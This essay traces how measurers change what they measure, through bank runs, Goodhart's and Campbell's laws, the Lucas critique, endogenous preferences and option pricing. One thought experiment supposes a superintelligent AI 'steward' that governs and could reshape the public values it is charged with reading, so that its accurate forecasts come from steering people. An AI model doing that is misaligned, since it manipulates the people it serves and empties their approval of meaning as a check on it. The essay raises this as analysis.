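# Reflexivity and performativity when a measurer shapes what it measures

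## What it means for a measurer to change what it measures

Reflexivity is the two-way dependence between a social fact and someone's estimate of it. A forecaster estimates next year's prices, or a court estimates what the public finds cruel. People who learn of the estimate, or live under decisions based on it, then behave differently, which changes the prices or opinions being estimated. The classic example is a bank run. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied the effect, mostly under different names.

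In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a false rumour in 1932 that a flourishing bank was insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, the growing queue alarms other depositors, and the bank becomes insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour which makes the belief true. He called the aftermath a "reign of error" because whoever spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof.

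Merton's main target was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they were strikebreakers. Men shut out of the unions and most other jobs then took strikebreaking work, and the unionists cited this to justify the exclusion. Merton noted that the strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where the unions let Black workers in.

Both stories run through the same loop:

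1. There is a fact, such as the bank's solvency.
2. Somebody takes a reading of it, which may be right or wrong.
3. People respond to the reading, or to what the reader does because of it.
4. The response changes the fact, and somebody reads it again.

Here, a measurer is any person, institution or machine that assesses a social fact and then publishes the assessment or acts on it. In Merton's example of a bank run, the measurers are hundreds of depositors, each judging the bank by the queue. A central bank or statistics office is one large measurer, and its assessments reach everybody at once.

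### Reflexivity, performativity and the Oedipus effect

Performativity is the power of a theory, forecast or measure to change the thing it describes, which is the path from the second step of the loop to the fourth. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject in machine learning, traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it was forecasting, and that economic forecasts were therefore bound to fail. Reflexivity is the wider term, and *Reflexivity unpacked* treats performativity as one component of it. A full loop also requires the reading to depend on the fact.

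The investor Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, explains why the full loop is a problem for knowledge. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may affect the listener, whose response may affect the speaker's feelings and therefore whether the statement is true. People ordinarily check a statement against the facts, but the check is not independent if the statement helped to produce those facts.

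Karl Popper, the philosopher of science under whom Soros studied, used the term "Oedipus effect" in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it predicts or describes. The name refers to the oracle's prophecy, which set off the events that led Oedipus to kill his father. The term is broader than Merton's because it does not require the prediction to start out false or to come true. Merton thought the effect was peculiar to human affairs (predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit), and Soros also uses it to distinguish social from natural science. Popper once agreed, but in *Unended Quest* he dropped the idea because expectations in biology, too, often help bring about what they anticipate. Where that border lies matters little compared with whether, in a given case, the thing being measured changes in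 response to the measurement.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a test for whether a belief helped to make itself true. Suppose a teacher believes a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The belief helped to produce the result if the pupil would have done badly had the teacher believed otherwise and everything else stayed the same. If the pupil would have done well anyway, the belief merely reflected the pupil's ability. For a prophecy to be self-fulfilling, Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the first situation for the second. The mistake is understandable because the second situation is common. Many pupils do well because they are able, and many banks fail because they are insolvent.

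Merton's own example, in which a rumour makes a sound bank fail, fits the historical record rather poorly. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. The bank survived in more than half of them. Among banks in the weakest tenth by financial health, a run was associated with a 59% chance of failure, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed. The researchers also identified 53 runs that newspapers had attributed to misinformation or confusion, the closest cases in the record to Merton's rumour. The bank failed in 11% of these, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. A rumour can therefore start a run on a sound bank, but the bank rarely fails as a result.

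Some sound banks survived runs by paying out and making a show of strength, others by borrowing from other banks, and others by suspending withdrawals, often while an examiner went through their accounts. A run did not immediately change the underlying state of their finances. Classroom experiments show a similar limit. In those that Biggs reviews, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils' IQ-test scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, a real but modest effect. Other research found that the influence of teachers' expectations tends to fade in later years. Feedback loops of this kind look weakest where what is measured depends partly on something the measurement cannot easily change. It is much less clear that this is true of a public's values than of a bank's solvency.

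### Readings that come true and readings that defeat themselves

A loop can also run the other way. Merton mentioned in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday pair of examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and gets the click it predicted. A navigation service predicts light traffic on a certain road, drivers switch to that road, and the traffic is heavy. (In between there may be a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it.)

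Self-defeating readings are often useful. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a woman who learns from a genetic test that she has a raised risk of breast cancer and has her breast tissue removed. The prediction then fails, which was the purpose of the test. Self-defeating readings are also easy to notice, because drivers stuck in traffic on a road that was forecast to be clear know that the forecast was wrong.

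Nobody gets that signal from a self-fulfilling reading. Mertens's main example is a coma patient whose tests predict a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. He might have died anyway or he might have recovered, but the record shows a correct prognosis in either case.

Checking a model's predictions against results may not reveal that using the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that decides to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a statistical model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the model ranks them low and they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it they die even sooner, so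 the model separates long survivors from short ones better than before, and the policy looks successful to anyone who checks only that measure of accuracy.

### Three channels

The third step of the loop, in which people respond, can happen in at least three ways.

People may act on a measure because something depends on it. A school whose budget depends on its test results will drill its pupils for the test. Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes this kind of effect. Biggs gives a much harsher example, in which interrogators torture an innocent prisoner to make him admit to being a terrorist. He will almost certainly confess, but he will still know that he is innocent.

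People may instead revise their expectations, as Merton's depositors did. Firms and households do the same in the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people adjust their behaviour when the government changes its policy rules. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a game of inflating a balloon, with each further puff a bigger gamble. People took more risk after reading an optimistic economic forecast and less after reading a pessimistic one, though the game was the same.

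The third possibility is that people change what they want. *Idea Technology and Ideology* comes close to this when it argues that a false theory of human nature can become true because people believe it, whereas astronomers' beliefs have no effect on how a planet moves. For example, a government office might report every year that citizens care less about privacy than they used to. If schools teach the finding and ministries plan around it, then after twenty years citizens might in fact care less about privacy, and the reports would look accurate because they had helped cause the change.

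Changes of this third kind, in what people want, are the hardest to detect. When people respond to stakes, the truth still exists outside the measure. The prisoner knows it, and a second test with no money at stake would show what the drilled pupils cannot do. When people revise their expectations, what they want usually stays the same. The depositor wanted her money before the rumour and still wants it afterwards, and an examiner can still inspect the accounts. But when a person's wants have changed, she is the main source of evidence about them, and she will sincerely report the new ones. A better survey will only record them more precisely. She is also unlikely to complain, because the standard she would have judged by has changed too.

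People often change their values for good reasons, such as an argument or a hard experience, so a change that follows a reading does not prove that the reading caused it, let alone that anything went wrong. To find out, one would want a similar public that never encountered the reading, but no such public exists when an authority speaks to everyone. Even an experiment may not show how the influence works. Biggs describes a study by Salganik and Watts in which visitors to a music site could see how often others had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers secretly inverted the ranking. The least popular songs became more popular, and the most popular ones less so. The download counts could not show whether listeners came to like the promoted songs or only expected to like them. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up, so the ranking did not fully determine listeners'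 tastes.

Popper had noticed a purer case in psychoanalysis. Freud admitted that analysts' theories often influenced their patients' dreams, and called these "obliging dreams". The analyst taught the patient a theory and then read the patient's dreams as evidence for it. Freud nevertheless held that this did not make his results less reliable, which understandably surprised Popper.

### Living readings and the steward

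Constitutions and other charters often use words like "cruel", "degrading" and "reasonable". One way to apply such a word is to ask what it covered for the people who adopted it. A living reading, which European courts call evolutive interpretation, instead lets the meaning follow society's present standards. Its appeal is that few people want an eighteenth-century idea of cruelty to govern a modern prison. But a judge who applies present standards has to find out what they are, or else the judge will be applying personal opinions instead. A living reading therefore needs a measurement, such as a count of recent laws, jury verdicts or poll answers. The US Supreme Court has made such counts in its Eighth Amendment cases on cruel and unusual punishment, and its rulings can then alter the laws that it will count next time.

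Even so, a court has a fairly weak influence on what people value, because it decides a limited number of cases, and families, churches, schools and newspapers operate independently of it. As a thought experiment, suppose instead that the interpreter is a steward, a superintelligent AI that holds governing power under a charter. The charter requires it to respect the public's values, which on a living reading are the values people hold now. The steward also teaches the public's children, advises the adults and runs the institutions they live under, so it can influence their values through all three channels at once.

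This problem can arise without bad intentions, and the steward's intelligence doesn't remove it, even if it allows for far better surveys than any court could run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor whose predictions affect people can be accurate either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards what it predicts. A steward that forecasts its citizens' opinions almost perfectly might be very good at either, and its accuracy alone would not show which.

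Such a steward's reading is evidence of what the public wants only if it would probably have come out differently had the public wanted something else. If, after a generation of the steward's schools and advice, the public would have approved of the steward's policies whatever it had wanted at the outset, its approval carries no information about those original wants, even if the steward is honest and the public sincere. But if some of what people want persists despite the teaching, as the appeal of the best songs persisted despite the false chart, the reading carries some information, and the problem is to work out how much.

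## When people respond to targets and policy rules

The Bank of England faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, with money rather than values. Its economists had found a statistical relationship that seemed to be a reliable guide to the economy. The Bank relied partly on this relationship when it reformed the banking system, but the relationship broke down within about two years. Charles Goodhart, who had helped estimate it, later made a joke about the experience, and people now call that joke Goodhart's law.

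### The Bank of England and the money supply

The relationship was the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms choose to hold, given their incomes and the interest rate. If it is stable, a government can infer spending from the quantity of money, and can hope to restrain inflation by restraining money. The International Monetary Fund took this view, and after the devaluation of 1967 it lent to Britain on condition that credit stayed below certain ceilings. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* later acknowledged that the ceilings made sense only if money and income moved together fairly steadily.

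In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it was, for both narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and broad money (£M3, which adds interest-paying deposits). The Bank already disliked the direct limits on bank lending that had applied more or less continuously since 1939, and the estimates gave it an argument for abolishing them. If people's demand for money responded to interest rates in a known way, the Bank could control the amount of money by changing interest rates and let the banks compete. The Treasury feared a surge in credit but eventually agreed, and the limits ended in 1971.

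Credit then grew rapidly. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted, and interest rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart attributes much of this growth to the reform itself, though critics blamed loose policy. The banks, newly free to compete, offered much better interest on large deposits. At times the deposit rate was so close to the loan rate that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back in a bank. Each such loan added to the measured money supply without anyone buying anything. Goodhart's equation had described how people behaved under the old controls, and the Bank had used it to justify removing them.

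In a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own short account, describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Many central banks had adopted monetary targets at the time. The oil shock and the property boom would have disturbed any monetary relationship, but the one that broke down worst was generally the one the central bank had chosen. Gerald Bouey, who ran Canada's central bank, supposedly remarked that his bank had not abandoned its monetary targets but that the targets had abandoned the bank. In Britain, the equation for M1, which the Bank of England had not preferred, kept working.

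The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. It is catchier than Goodhart's and claims more. Goodhart was talking about a regularity, a relationship between something the central bank hoped to control and something else it cared about. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good measure of progress in eliminating the disease. On this reading, the lesson is to target what one cares about instead of something believed to be related to it, and central banks have more or less done so by targeting inflation directly.

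That advice is sound when the thing of interest can be measured directly. It is less useful to an authority that wants to know what people value, because survey answers, votes and purchases are all proxies, observable things that stand in for those values.

A proxy can still carry information after it "collapses". British broad money surged before inflation did and fell back before inflation did, which strengthened most British monetarists' conviction that it was the number to watch. One episode during an oil shock is weak evidence for that view. Still, the Bank had lost its equation for interpreting broad money, which is a smaller loss than if broad money had become pure noise.

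### Campbell's law and the Atlanta schools

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s by studying social programmes. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in a paper discussed below, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime. He thought its main effect was that police left crimes out of the records or recorded them as less serious.

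Both parts of the law held in Atlanta. The school district set targets for results in a state test, paid bonuses to schools that met them and put heavy pressure on principals whose schools did not. An analysis of the 2009 answer sheets found an improbable number of wrong answers erased and replaced with right ones. In 2011, special investigators appointed by the governor of Georgia reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom had confessed. The cheating corrupted the indicator and also distorted the schooling, because a child whose score falsely showed that she could read was less likely to get extra help with reading.

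The investigators found that senior officials had ignored warnings about the cheating for years. *Goodhart's law* predicts something like this. An authority that sets a target often wants to show that it has met it, so it may change its own conduct or fail to intervene when it notices others manipulating the result. The measurer then has a stake in the measurement, which makes an outside check, such as the count of erasures, much more valuable.

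### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law can affect honest people too. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which pursuing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, and most of them work without cheating.

The most basic they call regressional. Suppose that schools differ in true quality, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A school's test score is its quality plus luck, and luck is independent of quality, also with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Both follow the usual bell curve.) Half of the variation in scores then comes from quality, so on average half of a school's lead is real. For a school that scores 3:

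expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of luck) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5

A minister who picks the top-scoring schools as models for the rest will be disappointed, even though nobody has cheated or even noticed the minister's interest. A better test narrows the gap between score and quality. If the variance of luck falls to 0.25, a score of 3 implies an expected quality of 2.4. But no proxy is exact, so the gap never closes entirely, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable.

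A measurer can correct scores for luck, and the correction sometimes changes the decision. Suppose quality across schools has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A small school's results swing a lot from year to year, so luck has a variance of 1 in its score, compared with only 0.25 in a large school's. If the small school scores 3 and the large one 2.5, their expected qualities after the correction are 1.5 and 2, so the large school now ranks higher.

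The same effect may explain part of what Goodhart saw. According to *Goodhart's law*, each country tended to choose the monetary measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes. Some of that stability was presumably luck, so the chosen measure's relationship with incomes would have tended to weaken more than those of the rejected measures, even if no banker had responded to the choice. This can hardly explain everything that happened in Britain, where the banks visibly changed their behaviour, but a breakdown in the chosen measure is not by itself proof that anyone reacted to it.

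Extremal failures happen when someone pursues a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal does not hold. The measurer's model may have been too simple all along, with an error too small to notice over the ordinary range, or the world may work differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so even a perfect rule for wind near the ground would fail higher up. Again, this can happen without anyone reacting to anything.

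In the causal variant, the authority's own action breaks the link. Even if a planner has an accurate map of wind speeds and builds windmills wherever it is windiest, enough windmills will slow the wind. The authority may also act on something between the goal and the proxy. For example, a government might judge public contentment by the number of complaints it receives, then close most of its complaints offices to save money. It may sincerely report the resulting fall in complaints as an improvement, but contentment may be the same or worse, and the number now depends mainly on how far people live from an office.

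Only the adversarial variant requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's standard example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Here the reward creates the behaviour that defeats it. In other cases, people already have goals of their own and act so that the authority's method of selection will serve them. For example, a legislature might pass a law partly to shift a court's count of such laws.

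Adversarial effects don't require lying, although the Atlanta teachers did lie. The borrowers who put their loans back in the bank took an offer that was open to them. A teacher who drills pupils on the kinds of question that usually come up may think this helps them. Dishonesty matters mainly because it leaves traces, such as erasure marks, and because an authority can punish it. Catching every liar would not change the regressional, extremal and causal effects, and much of the adversarial effect would remain.

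### The Lucas critique

A year after the Sydney conference, the American economist Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), a more systematic argument in which nobody is trying to influence a measure. Data from many countries showed that output was higher and unemployment lower when inflation was high, and the big statistical models of the day implied that a government could permanently raise output by allowing more inflation. Lucas argued that those models could forecast the next few quarters very well and yet provide no useful information about what such a policy would do.

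A simplified version of his model is enough to show why. Measure output in per cent, and suppose that

output = normal output + 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Producers in this model see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has increased, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. They discount any general rise they expected, but they mistake some of an unexpected rise for higher demand for their product and produce more.

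Suppose that people have expected zero inflation for many years, and that actual inflation has fluctuated around zero. An economist plots output against inflation, finds that the points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.5, and predicts that 4% inflation will add 2 points of output. In the first year of a new policy of 4% inflation, the prediction comes true, but people then begin to expect 4% inflation.

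| Actual inflation | Expected inflation | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | +2 points |
| 4% | 2% | +1 point |
| 4% | 4% | none |
| 0% | 4% | −2 points |

Once people expect 4% inflation, the policy no longer raises output, and a government that returns to zero inflation before expectations adjust loses 2 points of output. To keep the 2-point gain, it would have to keep inflation 4 points above what people expect. If they always expect last year's inflation, that means 4% this year, 8% next year and 12% the year after.

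The economist's line fitted the old data well, and more data from the same period would only have made the estimate more precise. Expected inflation never varied in those years, so no one could have learned from the data that it mattered. Accurate predictions under one policy are therefore not evidence that the predictions will stay accurate after the policy changes, which is probably the most important part of the critique for anyone who reads social facts and acts on them.

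The slope of 0.5 can also change, and a policy of frequent surprises reduces it. The slope depends on how producers interpret a surprising price, and they face the same problem as the minister with the test scores. Suppose they raise output by 1% for every 1% they believe demand has raised their own price relative to others. If local price movements and general price surprises each have a variance of 1, then on average half of an unexpected rise is local, and 1 × ½ gives the slope of 0.5. If an erratic central bank then triples the variance of general price surprises, only a quarter of an unexpected rise is local. The slope falls to 0.25, and a 4-point surprise adds only 1 point of output.

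Another of Lucas's examples shows that the errors can be large. Economists had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end and hurry to buy before they do. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect (probably somewhat less with realistic delays). In an extreme case, the factor was about seven.

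*Goodhart's law* treats the Lucas critique as the core of Goodhart's own law, because in both cases a change in control changes the behaviour of those under control. But the depositors of 1972 were responding to an offer, whereas the producers in Lucas's model are responding to a belief about the future. They don't care about the government's statistics, and most of them have never seen the economist's line. (Central banks that read market prices have a related difficulty with traders who are trying to guess the bank's next move.)

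### Lucas's remedy

Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policy if they modelled what determines the slope instead of treating it as a basic fact. According to *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), his idea was that only a model built on tastes, technology and the resources available to people could be a reliable basis for judging policies. In the example, the slope is the product of two quantities. The first is the share of a surprise that producers take to be local, which an economist can recalculate for any proposed policy. The second is how strongly producers respond to a real change in their relative price. This depends on technology, such as whether goods will keep in a warehouse, and on tastes, such as people's willingness to work more today in return for working less tomorrow. Lucas supposed that monetary policy changes neither technology nor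 tastes, so he expected the second quantity to be fairly stable.

The remedy also requires that people understand the policy. If a government follows a rule that everyone knows, an economist can work out what people will come to expect and how they will respond. When a government improvises, people learn slowly and unevenly what it is doing, and nobody can forecast their response. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict what citizens will do "must take the latter into their confidence". He noted that this fits well with a preference for democracy.

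This conclusion is attractive but unusual, since secrecy might seem the natural way to keep a measurement from disturbing what it measures. Openness works in Lucas's model because people's expectations can settle on a stable value. Once the government announces 4% inflation and delivers it, people expect 4%, so the forecast of 4% is a fixed point. This fixed point exists because what people want from their work and money has stayed the same throughout.

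### How often the critique matters

Hardly anyone disputes the logic, but economists have argued for decades about whether it matters much in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and looked for evidence. They found virtually none that supported the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular economic relationships. Their own illustration used the British demand for money, of all things. (Goodhart too had found one version of it, for M1, that held up.)

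The usual test of the Lucas critique is whether an equation's coefficients stayed the same when policy changed. If the central bank began to behave differently and the coefficients did not shift, then people apparently did not respond in the way Lucas had described. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the test to a model economy and concluded that in samples of realistic size it cannot detect the critique even when the critique holds. Stable coefficients are therefore only weak evidence against the critique.

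Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's artificial economy did not behave much like a real one, and built another in which people looked ahead and the central bank changed its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had over the previous decades. The Lucas critique was true in this economy by construction. Yet a simple statistical model that ignored expectations remained very stable when Rudebusch fitted it to the simulated data. Either a modest change in policy or a weak link between policy and behaviour could produce that result. In an extreme version where people were very forward-looking, the coefficient linking output to its own previous level varied by 0.28 across different policy rules. It varied much less in more plausible versions. Rudebusch concluded that the critique is correct but that its effect is usually small.

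Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in the standard tests. When the Federal Reserve began to respond much more aggressively to inflation around 1980, the random ups and downs of the American economy also became smaller. The tests assumed that these fluctuations had stayed the same size, which made shifts in the coefficients harder to see. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the coefficients had shifted, both in simulations and in American data.

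Economists may also have been seeing the critique in action without recognising it. Vansteenberghe's (2026) survey of this literature, *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, reports an argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro about why the link between inflation and unemployment seems to have faded. A competent central bank offsets changes in demand before they can move inflation, so little connection then appears in the data, however strong the underlying link is. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees however much fuel the boiler has to burn, and someone comparing only fuel use and temperature might wrongly infer that the boiler has no effect.

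Ericsson and Irons's failure to find much statistical support for the Lucas critique is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first looked, although Rudebusch's result still gives some reason to think that ordinary policy changes do limited damage to simple models. Some economists rely on the damage being limited. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that its method is open to the critique, but cites earlier arguments that the public will take a long time to notice a modest enough policy change. Lucas had anticipated this defence and found it weak. Some changes alter behaviour at once, such as a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, and slower changes in behaviour can still make a model's forecasts wrong over time. The models of his day roughly forecast the early phase of the inflation of the 1970s, but not the later worsening of the trade-off between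 inflation and unemployment.

Rudebusch's work may somewhat reassure an authority that makes small adjustments to one instrument, but not one that remakes schools, laws and public information all at once, because nobody has data on a change like that.

### Whether tastes stay put

Lucas's remedy has not always worked. Vansteenberghe cites tests by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer in which some models with forward-looking behaviour, the kind the critique was supposed to favour, were less stable than simpler models that extrapolate from the past. Calling a quantity a taste is therefore not enough to make it constant, although the tests do not show that tastes had changed, since a model can be wrong for many reasons.

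The classic defence of constant tastes is George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person. Changes in behaviour would then have to come from changes in prices, incomes or skills. For example, someone might come to love classical music after years of listening. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener's underlying tastes have not changed, but practice has built up skill, so an hour of music now produces more enjoyment.

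Stigler and Becker's assumption that tastes stay constant is useful because it makes economists look for something observable when a forecast fails. If they could blame a change in taste each time, they could explain any result, and so their theory would predict nothing. The weakness of the assumption is that an ingenious economist can redescribe almost any change in what people want as a change in their skills or circumstances, which makes it very hard to refute.

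It also becomes less useful for identifying public values. In the earlier example, citizens stop caring about privacy after twenty years of official reports that nobody cares about it any more. A charter that protects the public's values presumably means values such as privacy, and those have changed, even though the citizens' basic tastes may be the same and they may only have lost the skill of enjoying privacy. Those basic tastes are so abstract that no survey asks about them.

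Samuel Bowles took the opposite view in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), a review of evidence that markets and other economic institutions help to form what people want. He drew on work by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them direct their own work come to value self-direction outside work too, including in their children. People also choose jobs that suit their values, which would produce the same pattern, so Kohn and his colleagues interviewed the same men ten years later and found evidence that jobs and values influence each other. Bowles also cited anthropological comparisons in which societies that store a lot of food, as farmers and herders do, tend to raise children to be obedient, while hunters and gatherers put more weight on independence. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since the societies differ in many other ways.

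Bowles counted a change in behaviour as a change in preferences only if it lasted and carried over into situations where the original incentive was missing. Somebody who slows down for a speed camera may want to drive fast as much as ever. Much of the evidence falls short of this standard, but a few good cases are enough to show that institutions have some lasting effect on values and to refute the claim that policy never affects tastes.

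If Bowles is right, Lucas's remedy fails when an authority shapes tastes, because it relies on tastes staying fixed. The producers in the earlier example raised output by 1% for every 1% rise in their relative price. If twenty years of schooling in the virtue of hard work led them to raise it by 2% instead, the slope would double from 0.5 to 1. An economist who had treated the old response as a permanent feature of taste would then get the wrong answer, for the same reason as the economist who had trusted the original line.

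A deeper model could describe how schooling forms tastes. That might work for forecasting, provided that the way people learn values is itself stable and there are enough different kinds of schooling to compare. An authority that runs one system for everybody supplies very little of that variety. Vansteenberghe notes that data from a single regime cannot establish that a quantity is independent of policy. Even if the quantity has stayed stable through every past change of regime, we can only conjecture that it will stay stable through the next.

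Forecasting a policy's effects is also easier than judging whether they are good. Economists usually compare policies by asking which one gives people more of what they want, but that question is clear only if the policies don't change what people want. The producers' extra hours of work are a burden by the tastes they had before the schooling, but part of a good life by the tastes they have now. An economist might correctly forecast both judgments and still have no way to decide which should count.

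## When a theory or ranking remakes what it describes

The Bank of England's equation for broad money fitted past data well but broke down soon after the Bank relied on it. Almost the reverse happened in the Chicago options market of the 1970s. A new formula for the price of an option fitted poorly at first, traders began to use it, and within a few years it fitted very well. Sociologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the traders discovered that the formula was right or helped make it right.

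### From wedding vows to markets

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who explained it in a BBC radio talk in 1956. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Austin called such utterances performative because the speaker does something by speaking, and he thought them neither true nor false. They can still fail, for example if one of the couple is already married.

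In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, claiming that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" instead of just observing it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives the example of the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists who had trained under Milton Friedman and his colleagues. Under General Pinochet, they tried to rebuild Chile's economy along the free-market lines they had learned.

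Callon's claim is so broad that part of it is trivial. As Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out, an options exchange consists of things people do, so unlike Halley's comet it could not carry on without them. MacKenzie made the claim easier to test by dividing it into grades:

- Generic performativity means that traders, regulators or other people in the economy use a theory.
- Effective performativity means that their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
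- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that their use of it makes the economy more like the theory's description.
- Counterperformativity means that their use of it makes the economy less like that description.

People can use a theory without it having any effect. Some critics have suggested, for example, that the United States' radio spectrum auctions would have turned out much the same without the much-praised help of game theory.

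Barnesian performativity resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but Merton's prophecies start out false and work through people's beliefs. MacKenzie did not want to imply that a theory must be false to have this effect. He also noted that a model built into software or a trading routine can move prices even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it.

### The Black-Scholes formula

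A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a certain date. Around 1970 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) worked out that under idealised conditions the option's value does not depend on how likely the share is to rise.

A much simplified example shows why. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share tomorrow for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. Suppose someone buys half a share for $50, using $45 of borrowed money and $5 of her own. Tomorrow the half share will be worth $55 or $45, so after repaying the loan she will have $10 or nothing, as if she had bought the option. The option should therefore also cost $5. If it cost $7, a trader could sell it, buy half a share the same way, and keep the remaining $2 without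 risk.

The calculation didn't use the chance of a rise, but the size of the possible movements matters a lot. If tomorrow's share price could be either $120 or $80, half a share and a $40 loan would match the option, which should then cost $10. The real formula extends this reasoning to a share price that changes continuously and a trader who constantly adjusts the holding. It assumes that prices follow a random walk in which very large jumps are extremely rare. Traders can look up or measure fairly directly every input except volatility, which is how much the share price fluctuates.

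Traders can also use the formula in reverse, to infer a share's volatility from the price of an option. This is called the option's implied volatility. In the example, an option price of $10 implies movements of $20 in the share. Two options on the same share ought to have the same implied volatility, even if they give the right to buy at different prices, because volatility is a property of the share. A graph of implied volatility against those purchase prices should therefore be a flat line, and checking whether it was flat became the main test of the model.

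### How prices came to fit

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the first day. Actual prices were 30–40% higher. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that Gladstein phoned Scholes in a panic to say that Scholes's model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and told him it was right, and Gladstein ran down the hall to ask for more money to sell the overpriced options.

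Before the Chicago exchange opened, Black and Scholes tested their formula on the small, informal options market in New York and found only an approximate fit. One of Scholes's students then found that early prices in Chicago fitted even less well. But by the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies had become economically insignificant, according to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003).

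Black himself helped to bring this about by selling traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options on the same share that had different implied volatilities. Traders would buy the cheaper option and sell the more expensive one, which raised the low price, lowered the high one, and flattened the line on the graph. When the economist Mark Rubinstein tested the model on prices from the late 1970s, he was looking for the same discrepancies that traders had made money by removing. MacKenzie and Bamford hypothesize that the traders helped the model pass.

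The model's assumptions about the market, including free trading and unlimited borrowing, were wildly unrealistic in 1973 but later became less so. Computers and free-market politics contributed much to this change, but the model also directly helped make the borrowing assumption more realistic. American rules limited how much people could borrow to buy shares. Regulators came to exempt the exchange's professional dealers from these limits if their shareholdings roughly matched the amounts that the model prescribed for offsetting the risk of their options.

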